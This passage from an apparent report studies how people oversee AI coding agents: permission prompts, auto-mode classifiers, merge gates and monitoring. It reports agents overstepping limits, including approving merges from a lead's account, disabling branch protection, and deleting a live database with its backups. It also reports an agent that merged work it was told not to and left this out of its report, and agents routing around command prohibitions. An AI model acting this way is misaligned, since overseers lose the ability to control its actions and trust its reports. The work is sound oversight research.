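Anthropic also compared the harm done in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious unintended harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

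These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk in an ordinary session. The comparison also depends on why the system flagged each session. If it flagged many auto mode sessions for actions that the classifier then blocked, those harmless sessions would lower the auto mode figure. Users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for risky work. The gap is consistent with the experiment but is much weaker evidence than the experiment that the classifier prevented the harm.

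### Do careful engineers approve more carefully?

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found no sign that those who work on dangerous systems, or who read code closely, pay more attention to approval prompts. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant.

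The survey included 65 developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm if they failed. For six of the seven types of action, these developers reported approving actions without close review more often than the other respondents did. The researchers recruited volunteers through social media and a survey platform, so the result may not hold for engineers at a pump manufacturer, but it gives the manufacturer no reason to assume that its engineers review actions more closely.

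Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve, without careful review, four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and changes to live systems.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of 107 practitioners said they read approval requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Three quarters said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. People may well intend to do this, but Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw.

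The closest independent experiment had a less extreme result. Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day, in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. Participants who decided whether to allow each action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

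In a second group, an AI model reviewed the 18 actions first and passed 10 to the participants, including all seven that went too far. The participants blocked only 53.9% of those seven. A third group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked about 40%, mainly because most of their rules only told the assistant to ask for approval, which they then gave.

These people refused far more often than Anthropic's testers, but they had an easier job. They made at most 18 decisions, each prompt described the action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were unauthorised. An engineer who sees one dangerous command among hundreds of terse, harmless ones has much less reason to stay alert.

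### How people get used to warnings

Approval fatigue is a case of habituation, in which people respond less to something that keeps recurring. The research review *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* describes a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 after they had seen it three times.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) used brain scans and eye tracking over a five-day working week and found that people's attention to warnings declined but partly recovered overnight. In a separate three-week experiment, people installing phone apps heeded permission warnings less and less. Warnings that kept changing their appearance held people's attention better.

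The same paper cites a similar experiment to Anthropic's, by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues. People saw the same message repeatedly in quick succession, and when its text changed, only 14% noticed immediately. The tasks were different, so the similarity to Anthropic's 13.6% is partly luck, but in both experiments most people responded to a familiar dialog box without taking in its new text.

Habituation can even affect warnings people have never seen. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025) reports three experiments in which people who were used to routine notifications also paid less attention to new security warnings that resembled them. Making the warnings look or work differently reduced the effect. A coding tool could likewise use a different kind of approval prompt for dangerous commands, but it would first have to detect which commands were dangerous, and a tool that can detect them could also block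 them.

People don't ignore every warning, however. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) recorded more than 25 million security warnings in web browsers. Users continued past only a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious sites and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past 33% of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections and 70% of Chrome's, according to Dark Reading's *Chrome Users More Likely To Ignore Security Warnings*. This gap suggests that the design of a warning matters. Most people see these warnings far less often than a developer sees permission prompts.

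### How the classifier works and what it misses

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three ways of handling an agent's actions. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead automatically. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead automatically, because people can inspect and undo them later. A classifier checks everything else, including shell commands and access to websites.

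The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons through the case and makes the final decision. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. After a block, the agent usually tries a safer route, and after repeated blocks the tool goes back to asking the user for approval.

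Anthropic's early tests show what the second stage gains and costs:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 simulated cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but increases the number of dangerous actions that get through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for overreaching actions could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

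*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) focused on requests like this, where the goal is clear but the permitted scope is not. In the April test, auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded that scope. More than a third of actions that changed something were file edits inside the project, which the classifier never checked. Of the actions it did check, it missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases and tested an early version, so these rates don't apply to everyday work, but they do show how much the classifier depends on precise instructions.

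Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. In adversarial tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, it missed 12% of simulated dangerous actions before the changes and 7% after.

Another danger is prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions to the agent in a web page or file. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks switched off, the average success rate against Claude models was only 0.09%, so nearly all of the protection came from the models themselves. Willison doubts that auto mode could stop an agent from installing a malicious package if the project's instructions presented it as a normal step before testing.

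These checks on an agent's actions don't reduce the need for someone to review the code. They would not catch the fault in the infusion pump, for example. The agent introduced the single mute timer by editing a file inside the project, so auto mode would have let the edit through unchecked. Even if the classifier had examined the edit, its rules cover things like deletion, data leaks and access, and a badly designed timer breaks none of them.

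### Sandboxes and fixed prohibitions

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach. The pump's engineer could give the agent a copy of the code on a machine with no internet connection and no access to real pumps. The agent could then run commands freely and, at worst, ruin the copy. This protection doesn't depend on anyone's attention, but Anthropic notes that each new capability needs configuring and that access to a network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

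Wu, Chen and colleagues built Caper to give the approver better information. It takes a snapshot, runs the command in a sandbox and reports which files the command changed and which connections it attempted. An AI approver then decides whether to keep the result or restore the snapshot. They tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a seemingly ordinary tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. With auto mode's own check, using a GPT model as the classifier, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. Replacing that check with Caper, while keeping the same agent and approver model, reduced this to 6.9%.

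Being stricter without the report worked poorly, because Caper's approver then blocked 62% of harmless commands that looked identical to the dangerous ones, compared with 1% when it had the report. People at a permission prompt face the same problem, and a message that the command "deletes the source folder" would probably help them too, although the researchers didn't test this. Caper can't undo effects outside the sandbox, so it couldn't protect against a command that had already changed the settings of a connected pump.

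Fixed prohibitions are simpler. Anthropic's "hard denies" block certain actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside service, even if the user asks for them in auto mode. Companies can add their own, so the pump manufacturer could forbid any command that sends software to a pump. But an agent can often reach the same result another way. Ji and colleagues found that when the expected command was unavailable, agents edited the underlying files instead. A prohibition is safer when the agent also lacks the password or network connection it would need to carry out the forbidden action.

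### Approving a plan instead of each step

People can also make fewer but larger decisions by approving a plan that the agent writes and then carries out with few further requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that users scrutinise plans more.

The higher rejection rate doesn't show that people catch more errors in plans. A user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another design, want a smaller change or have just remembered a requirement. To measure the detection rate, researchers would have to plant faults in plans, as Anthropic did with commands.

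Plan approval still has a practical advantage for the pump, because an engineer can spot a mistake before the agent writes any code if the plan is detailed enough. The mistake is visible in "store one muted-until time for the whole pump" but not in "add a two-minute mute". The agent may also depart from an approved plan. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 51% of developers said they had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had requested.

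### High-stakes changes

Despite its results, Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when Claude makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. In its earlier article, Anthropic says auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" in such cases.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most tasks but checks each action by hand when a session affects production infrastructure. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers let agents work overnight on the measures used to evaluate its driving software, but forbid the most dangerous commands. Anthropic chose to publish these customer examples, and they include no detection rates.

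The advice is hard to reconcile with the experiment, in which people missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Carefully reviewing a rare, important change is a different task from answering a stream of prompts, but nobody has shown how much better people do at it. For the pump manufacturer, the important actions might include changing the safety test records or sending a new version to hospitals. It would be unwise to switch off the classifier for these and rely on a person alone. The manufacturer could keep it on, show the engineer what the action will change, and let routine commands run in a sandbox so that the engineer hasn't already clicked through sixty prompts when an important one appears.

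## Approving merges and releases

Permission prompts cover what an agent does while it works. Merges and releases need separate approvals, and auditors and safety assessors treat the record of those approvals as evidence that a second person agreed. That evidence is weaker now that agents can operate a person's account.

### The merge gate and the release decision

GitHub and similar platforms keep the shared code in a main branch, while people and agents prepare changes in separate branches. A team sets up a merge gate by protecting the main branch, and can then require each change to pass chosen tests and have approval from an account other than the author's. The platform can also cancel an approval if anyone alters the change afterwards, so that nobody can get a harmless version approved and then merge a different one.

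An approver can look at the diff, the test results and the reviewers' comments. The platform records which account approved which revision of the code and when, but not whether the approver looked at any of this material.

Requiring a second person to approve a change is an example of separation of duties, the principle that no one person should control a change from start to finish. Banks follow this principle when one employee enters a large payment and another releases it. Separation of duties overlaps with independence in safety standards, but it guards against fraud as well as mistakes. An approver who confirms that a change is genuine and that its tests passed may therefore satisfy an auditor without understanding the code.

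A release decision covers everything merged since the last version. For the infusion pump, release is a separate stage with its own evidence. Online services often have no such stage, and a release can be a merge into a branch whose code the servers run automatically. The approver then sees the same kind of screen as for any other merge.

The second party approving a merge no longer has to be a person. Since September 2026, GitHub's Copilot reviewer has been able to submit approvals that count towards a project's required number (Bashi, 2026, *Who Approved This?*). Anthropic's review agents comment on nearly every internal pull request but don't approve them.

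### The approvals at Bashi AI

Bashi is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup whose software reads borrowers' financial documents and drafts credit memos. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines how a firm protects its customers' data. Under SOC 2, firms are expected to authorise, test and approve changes in a controlled way. The standard doesn't require a second person to approve each change, but Bashi AI chose to offer such approvals as its evidence.

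The engineering team consisted of Bashi and two software engineers. Bashi ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. The agents had no accounts of their own, so they used his GitHub account to open, approve and merge pull requests and to change branch protection. When an engineer submitted a change, one of Bashi's sessions reviewed it and approved it from his account, usually through a script that first confirmed that the tests had passed.

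The study covers all 786 pull requests that the team merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Agents had a recorded or probable part in 657 of them. From 3 October the merge gate stayed on without interruption, and the team merged 263 changes into the main branch, not counting automatic updates by a bot. All 263 had an approval from an account other than the author's:

| Account that gave the valid approval | Account that opened the pull request | Merges |
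|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | Bashi's | 185 |
| An engineer's | The other engineer's | 7 |
| Bashi's only, submitted by an agent | An engineer's, with signs of agent work | 57 |
| Bashi's only, submitted by an agent | An engineer's, without such signs | 14 |

The last two rows total 71 merges, or 27%. In 57 of them, one agent at least helped build the change and another agent submitted the approval, but GitHub showed one colleague approving another's work.

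Bashi made some of the decisions in those 71 cases himself and let a session pass them on, and he left others to the session. He kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now find out.

The other 192 approvals may not rest on close reading either. One engineer told Bashi that AI review agents read the diff, ran the tests and drafted the review. The engineer then checked the agents' findings and decided what to post, usually without reading every line. Bashi had no transcripts from the engineers' computers, so he couldn't check whether agents had also submitted any of the engineers' approvals.

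Bashi studied his own firm. He directed the agents, held administrator rights, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper with Claude's help. The two engineers report to him, which may have softened their answers. The figures come from one repository, and the gate was fully on for only two weeks. But the findings are unflattering to the company, and Bashi had the agents' saved transcripts, which researchers who study public projects usually lack. He matched the approval commands in them to GitHub's records, and a hand check of 15 matches found no errors.

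### Checking the gate from the records

A pull request can show an approval and a passing test even if the code had neither when the team merged it. Suppose an engineer approves the pump's mute function at 10:00, and at 10:05 the agent adds a correction. Tests on the corrected version start at 10:06, someone merges it at 10:07, and the tests pass at 10:15. The engineer approved only the older version, and nobody knew the test result when the corrected version was merged.

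Bashi wrote a check that finds such cases from GitHub's stored records. For each merged pull request, it takes the last revision before the merge and applies two conditions:

1. An account other than the author's approved that exact revision before the merge. The approval must be that reviewer's latest verdict, and nobody may have cancelled it.
2. The required test ran on that exact revision, and both started and finished before the merge. If it ran more than once, the latest run that started before the merge must have passed.

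A merge passes only if it meets both conditions. On a protected branch GitHub should already guarantee this, so the check is mainly useful for finding merges that the protection didn't cover. The results, again without the bot's updates, were:

| Period | Merges | Valid approval | Valid test | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
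| Gate on, from 3 October, all branches | 273 | 267 | 267 | 267 |
| Gate on, main branch only | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 |

Even in the setup period, 97% of merges had a valid test, but only 27% had a valid approval, mostly because administrators could merge without approval.

The last row includes the 71 merges that rested on an agent's approval. They pass because the check compares accounts, revisions and times, which were all in order. Bashi did not measure how many faulty changes the gate stopped, so the gate could have any detection rate and still score perfectly on this check.

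### How merges got past the gate

Some merges failed the check because agents had switched the protection off. On 29 September a script reduced the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the rule ten seconds later. During an urgent security repair over the next two days, scripts lifted the rule for administrators before each merge and restored it afterwards. The company had recorded this as an emergency, and SOC 2 allows for emergency changes. But 17 merges into protected branches lacked a valid approval or test in the transition period. Of these, 13 were approved only after the merge and four were never approved.

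A different failure occurred on 1 October, when the merge script checked a pull request's overall status instead of the required test. It merged four changes and logged them as passing, although three had failed the test and no run had started for the fourth. The protection was off at the time, so nothing else blocked the merges. Bashi AI has since changed the script to check the required test.

The third kind of gap was outside the protected branches. Agents had built a redesign of the user interface as a stack of eight pull requests, each building on the one below. One engineer approved all eight within ten minutes. An agent then merged the upper seven downwards, one into the next, in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the pull request below it, so six of the seven were merged with approvals for outdated revisions and before their tests had started. The tests all passed about ten minutes later.

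None of this broke the company's rule, which covered only the main and production branches. The combined change then had to pass the gate to the main branch, where GitHub cancelled the old approval and required a new one. The engineer gave the new approval 34 minutes after the agent finished combining the stack. The change was 1,325 lines long, which would take almost nine hours to read at the speed of Fagan's code inspections. The engineer may have studied the parts earlier or relied on review agents, but the record doesn't show which.

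In two more cases, just after the study's cutoff, an engineer approved a change "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals, and Bashi's account merged the changes without the fix. A reviewer who approves the pump's mute function "provided someone tests it with two alarms" would have the same problem. It is safer to request changes and approve after the test.

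A strict gate also creates repetitive work. After 28 September, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals because the code had changed after the approver looked at it. In 29 of these cases, the change only brought the branch up to date with the shared code. One engineer said that approving again when the diff was the same took "close to zero effort". Spending so little effort is reasonable for a single update, but doing so repeatedly trains approvers to click quickly, as permission prompts do.

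The agents caused no new kind of failure here, since people also share passwords, bypass rules in emergencies and write scripts that read the wrong field. But the agents did these things routinely, and an account that can both approve a change and suspend the approval rule doesn't really constrain whoever is using it. Written instructions didn't reliably restrain the agents either. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests and didn't mention this in its report.

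### Whether formal approval reduces failures

Companies argued about how to approve software changes long before coding agents arrived. Many large organisations send important changes to a change advisory board, a group of managers and specialists outside the team that wrote the code. The best-known research on these boards comes from DORA, a programme now at Google that surveys software professionals every year.

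DORA's *Accelerate* (2019) found that respondents whose organisations required approval from an outside board or senior manager for significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be "low performers". It found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a failure in service. Organisations with more approvals released larger batches of changes less often, and larger batches were associated with more failures. DORA recommends approval by a colleague during development, backed by automatic tests.

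These are correlations from a survey. DORA measures performance partly by how often and how quickly a team releases, so a board that delays releases makes a team a lower performer almost by definition. The result for failures is more relevant to safety, but cause and effect may run the other way. DORA notes that organisations often add approvals after releases go wrong. If the organisations with the most fragile software are the ones that set up boards, a board could prevent some failures and still appear useless in the comparison.

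An earlier book by DORA researchers, also called *Accelerate*, reached a similar result. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes its conclusion that outside approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all". According to *Chapter 7*, a reader's notes on the book, the book separately found that requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no significant correlation with performance. This finding is the closest of these to safety-critical work, where nobody proposes sending every change to a board, but it gives little support for or against such approval.

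*Implementing technology change*, by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, uses records of more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. The boards that reviewed major changes approved over 90% of them, and some boards rejected none all year. About 3.8% of major changes led to an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes.

The higher failure rate may reflect the greater complexity of major changes rather than harm done by the boards. Teams may also fix or withdraw weak proposals before a board sees them, so the approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Still, the FCA questioned how well boards that reject nothing work as a check. Only 1.5% of emergency changes, which skip or shorten some of the usual checks, led to new incidents, but this may be an undercount because firms often make these changes when an incident is already open. Firms whose rules for managing changes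 had been in place for more than a year had fewer incidents, so the data don't support abandoning formal control altogether.

AI has since increased the number of changes. According to Harvey's summary of that year's research in *DORA 2025* (2025), AI raises output but often reduces stability. Google Cloud (2025) adds that more changes lead to instability when a team lacks strong automated tests and quick feedback. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) disputes the idea that good engineering practice protects a team. In its customers' data, volume rose and quality fell at every later stage of the work. Faros sells tools that measure such things, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026) reports that DORA now attributes the dip in performance after a company adopts AI partly to strain on approval systems built for less code.

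These results describe the effect of AI on whole teams and don't show who should approve AI-generated code. DORA prefers a colleague as the approver, but agents have already overloaded colleagues with reviews. The lesson about small batches is also hard to apply to the pump. An online service can release twenty small changes a day and reverse a bad one within minutes. A hospital can't keep reinstalling its pumps' software, and reversing a change won't undo an injury. The manufacturer can still merge in small steps, but the release will be a large batch that needs a proper decision.

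### Senior sign-off at Amazon

In March 2026 Amazon appeared to have chosen the kind of remedy that DORA warns against. Its shopping site had had four serious incidents in a week, including one that kept customers from checking out for about six hours. The Financial Times obtained an email about the problems from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's technology. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relayed the newspaper's account that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change.

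In a public statement, Amazon called reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI "false". It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools, when an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said the Financial Times had corrected some of its original claims.

Other reports make the episode harder to judge. According to the Financial Times, an early version of a document for the meeting on the outages named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but the reference was deleted before the meeting. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) also cites documents obtained by CNBC in which Treadwell announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site. NDTV describes the measures as a 90-day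 reset affecting roughly 335 systems. Extra checks for critical systems are compatible with Amazon's denial, since they could apply to all changes there, whether a person or AI wrote them.

No public evidence shows whether the extra checks worked. Amazon had said it saw no compelling evidence of more incidents with AI tools, but it released no data that outsiders could use to test this, according to Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*. Even a fall in outages over 90 days would have been hard to attribute to the checks, because the company was also fixing the faults that had caused earlier outages.

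If Amazon's account is right, a sign-off rule for AI-written code would not have covered the one incident that involved AI, because a person took the action. A senior engineer who knew that the wiki was out of date might have prevented the incident. A limit on how much of the site one mistake could affect might also have prevented it, and Amazon said in its statement that its systems let the error spread further than they should have.

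In June, Amazon's top security engineer argued that human approval of AI actions breaks down with repetition, saying, "Humans are not terribly consistent" (Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*).

### Approvers who answer for code they can't judge

Suppose a company did adopt the rule that the Financial Times described, and one senior engineer signed off for eight colleagues. If each colleague submitted five 100-line changes a day, the engineer would have 4,000 lines to approve each day. Reading them at 150 lines an hour would take about 27 hours. The engineer would have to approve most of the code without reading it, and would still be its named approver after an accident.

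The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, despite having little control over what it did, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

The idea fits some approvers better than others. Bashi's name is on 71 approvals that an agent submitted, but he designed the arrangement and could have changed it, so holding him responsible is fair. An engineer at the pump company who approves the faulty mute function has made a mistake but has less control, because managers decided how many changes one person approves in a day and whether the agent may write its own tests. If the company retrains or dismisses the engineer without changing those decisions, the next approver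 will be in the same position.

Naming one person may still be worthwhile, because someone who expects to answer for a decision may look harder. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues read every line because coworkers relied on the code. Public software projects with AI policies often depend on this kind of responsibility. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, in which 118 had a policy on AI contributions and 74% of those policies required human involvement. But responsibility doesn't reliably make people more careful. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers of systems that could hurt people were no more careful with permission prompts than other developers.

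It is fair to hold an approver responsible if that person had the time to examine the evidence, the knowledge to judge it and the power to refuse. Railway rules protect the power to refuse at the highest integrity levels, where a project manager can't overrule the validator. Time and knowledge depend on the employer. A company can check whether an approver has enough time with a calculation like the one above. If the work would take 27 hours a day, the company shouldn't treat the signature as evidence that someone examined the code.

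### What an approval record needs to show

An approval record has to show that a person, not an agent, made the decision. Bashi recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from a list of people. The list is needed because any GitHub account that can open a pull request can also submit reviews. Agents would also be unable to change the branch protection, and the company would log every such change with a reason. An agent's note that "the lead has approved this" is not proof, since the agent can write it whether or not it is true, so the approval has to come through a channel that no agent can use.

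The record also has to identify the exact revision and test run behind the decision, and the team has to decide at what stage it needs them. Anthropic merges more than 30,000 changes a day and now runs its automatic tests after the merge but before the software goes into use, so a check for tests before the merge would miss them. Bashi AI had not yet tried most of these measures when the paper appeared, and no auditor had assessed its evidence.

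Even then, the record would only show that a person pressed the button. Both of Bashi's engineers said that review mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or boundary values, and added little when they only reread the code or repeated the automatic tests. An approver could therefore record one thing that they checked for themselves. For a release of the pump's software, the record might look like this:

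| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | The exact revision installed on the test pump |
| Approver | A named engineer who neither wrote the code nor prompted the agent, using a security key that agents can't operate |
| Evidence received | Test reports for this revision, known faults, the alarm requirement |
| Own check | Silenced a blocked-tube alarm and let air into the tube 30 seconds later |
| Result | No sound for another 90 seconds |
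| Decision | Refused; each alarm needs its own mute timer |
| Time spent | 2 hours 10 minutes |

An approver could invent the fourth and fifth rows, but an assessor could check them against the pump's own log. If the log showed no air alarm at that time, the assessor would know that the test never took place. An approval that says only "Looks good to me" can't be checked against the log. A record that can be checked this way takes hours to produce, which is practical for a few releases a year but not for hundreds of merges a week. For merges, the manufacturer could ask for the record only when a change touches the alarms or the motor.

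## The monitor: watching agents, pipelines and running software

A monitor has to notice problems in something that is still running, while there is time to act, whereas reviewers and approvers judge something that has stopped changing. The table separates an agent at work, the pipeline (the automatic steps that build, test and release the code) and the software after release.

| What the person watches | Signal | How fast it arrives | What the person can still stop or undo |
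|---|---|---|---|
| An agent at work | Commands and edits in its log, its written reasoning, a run that takes unusually long | Seconds | Stop the run and discard its edits, but not recall a message or recover data that has no backup |
| The pipeline | Failed or missing tests, build errors, an unexpected release | Minutes to hours | Block the merge or release; almost everything is reversible until users have the software |
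| Released software | Crashes, error rates, device logs, complaints | Seconds for an online service, days to years for a pump | Halt the rollout or restore the old version, but not reverse an injury |

A person monitoring an agent may have only seconds to stop it from doing damage. In April 2026, an agent deleted a startup's live database and all its volume backups with a single request. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026). A person watching the log would have had to read the request, understand it and stop the agent within that time. With some agents, users can't easily step in until the agent finishes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found this with 5 of the 30 agents it examined, not all of them coding agents.

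People mostly check a pipeline when something turns red. A missing test can be more dangerous than a failed one because it may not turn anything red. At Bashi AI, for example, the script logged a change as passing although no test run had started. Someone has to compare the tests that ran with the tests that should have run.

Released software produces many signals. *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code*, a Help Net Security article on a survey by the monitoring company New Relic, mentions rising error rates between services and odd patterns in login data. The infusion pump with the single mute timer would produce neither. It doesn't crash or report an error when it stays silent, because its code is running as written.

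### How often people interrupt agents

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed seldom watched their agents live, but usage records show that people do sometimes step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full auto-approval (no permission prompts) in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.

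Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but users also interrupt for reasons other than catching an error. An AI model sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and even this group includes cases where the user had forgotten to mention something. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user already had enough help, in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally, and in 5% the user changed the requirements.

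The rise has other possible explanations. Experienced users may give Claude harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and so have more to correct. They also see fewer permission prompts, so they have to interrupt Claude to stop a bad command that a new user would refuse at the prompt. Refusing a command at the prompt doesn't count as an interruption.

Suppose Claude makes a mistake in 100 out of 1,000 turns. A new user interrupts 50 times, 25 of them because of a mistake, and refuses 15 more mistakes at permission prompts, catching 40 in total. An experienced user sees no prompts and interrupts 90 times, 35 of them because of a mistake. The experienced user interrupts nearly twice as often but catches fewer mistakes. Anthropic didn't count Claude's mistakes, so its figures can't show whether experienced users really catch fewer than new users.

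Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, intervened less over time. From August to December 2025, their average fell from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents this as good news too, and it may well be. But if both more and fewer interventions can be a good sign, the number alone is a poor measure of oversight.

In an independent dataset, the interruption rate was lower and stable over the months of the study. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, but after about 46% of turns they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure.

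One reason is that people usually have little time to watch. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds in this dataset and 45 seconds in Anthropic's. But the longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least 55 minutes.

Baumann and colleagues also provide some evidence that the number of remaining faults can't be determined by counting interventions. Users interrupted and pushed back at similar rates whether the agent wrote all of the committed code or none of it. Yet a scanning tool flagged 0.47 suspected new security flaws per 1,000 lines in commits written almost entirely by agents, nearly four times the 0.12 in commits written by people. Some of the flagged lines may be harmless, and people may use agents for different kinds of projects.

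### Why watching is hard for people

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed signals. His test used a plain dial with a pointer that jumped forward once a second. The pointer made a double jump twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, or about once for every 150 ordinary jumps. Participants had to press a key when they saw a double jump.

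Participants typically did this for two hours. In Mackworth's 1948 results, they missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Most of the decline comes early, so a second hour of watching is not much worse than the end of the first. The air force responded by shortening its operators' shifts.

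Few agent turns last half an hour, so the decrement matters most for long runs and for people who watch many agents through a working day. In one respect, these people have a harder job than the radar operators, because Mackworth's participants knew exactly what they were waiting for, and a double jump looks different from a single one. In the pump's case, the log would show that the agent edited the alarm code and passed both tests it ran. An engineer could watch every line with full attention and see nothing wrong, since the fault is in the content of the edit. To find it, the engineer would have to review the edit itself.

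In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued more broadly that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable at it, and then ask a person to check that the automation is working. She cited vigilance research suggesting that even motivated people can't keep their attention on a source where little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm could do the watching instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

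Taking over is also difficult. People keep a skill by using it, and operators who only watch get little practice. Yet they have to take over when something unusual has happened, which takes more skill than normal. They also need to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge observed that plant operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. She concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

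This argument applies well to coding agents. An engineer who prompted an agent and skimmed the result has to find the timers in the alarm code while the pump is malfunctioning, whereas one who wrote the code would know where they were. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey of 300 engineering leaders at large British and American companies, who estimated that 35% of AI-generated code goes into use before their teams fully understand it. AI can help with the diagnosis, but 93% of respondents said that a false statement by an AI had led someone to misidentify the cause of a problem. The survey's publisher, Undo, sells debugging software, and the figures are managers' estimates, not measurements.

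The operators Bainbridge described had to keep a chemical process or an aircraft under control by hand, whereas an engineer can usually stop a coding agent and think. Her argument applies more strongly to released software, which often has to keep running while someone works out what is wrong.

A company can measure how well people take over from an agent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes recording, among other things, whether the alert came at the right moment, how long the person took to acknowledge it, how long they took to gain competent control, and what the agent did in the meantime. Suppose an engineer acknowledges an alert in one minute but needs another nine to understand it. An agent that runs a command every five seconds will have run 120 commands by then. Pausing the agent when the alert goes off is safer than letting it continue until the engineer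 understands the problem.

### Alarm thresholds and rare faults

People can't watch everything, so most monitoring relies on a program that raises an alarm when a measurement crosses a threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer faults but causes more false alarms. To reduce both, the team needs a measurement that better distinguishes faults from normal operation.

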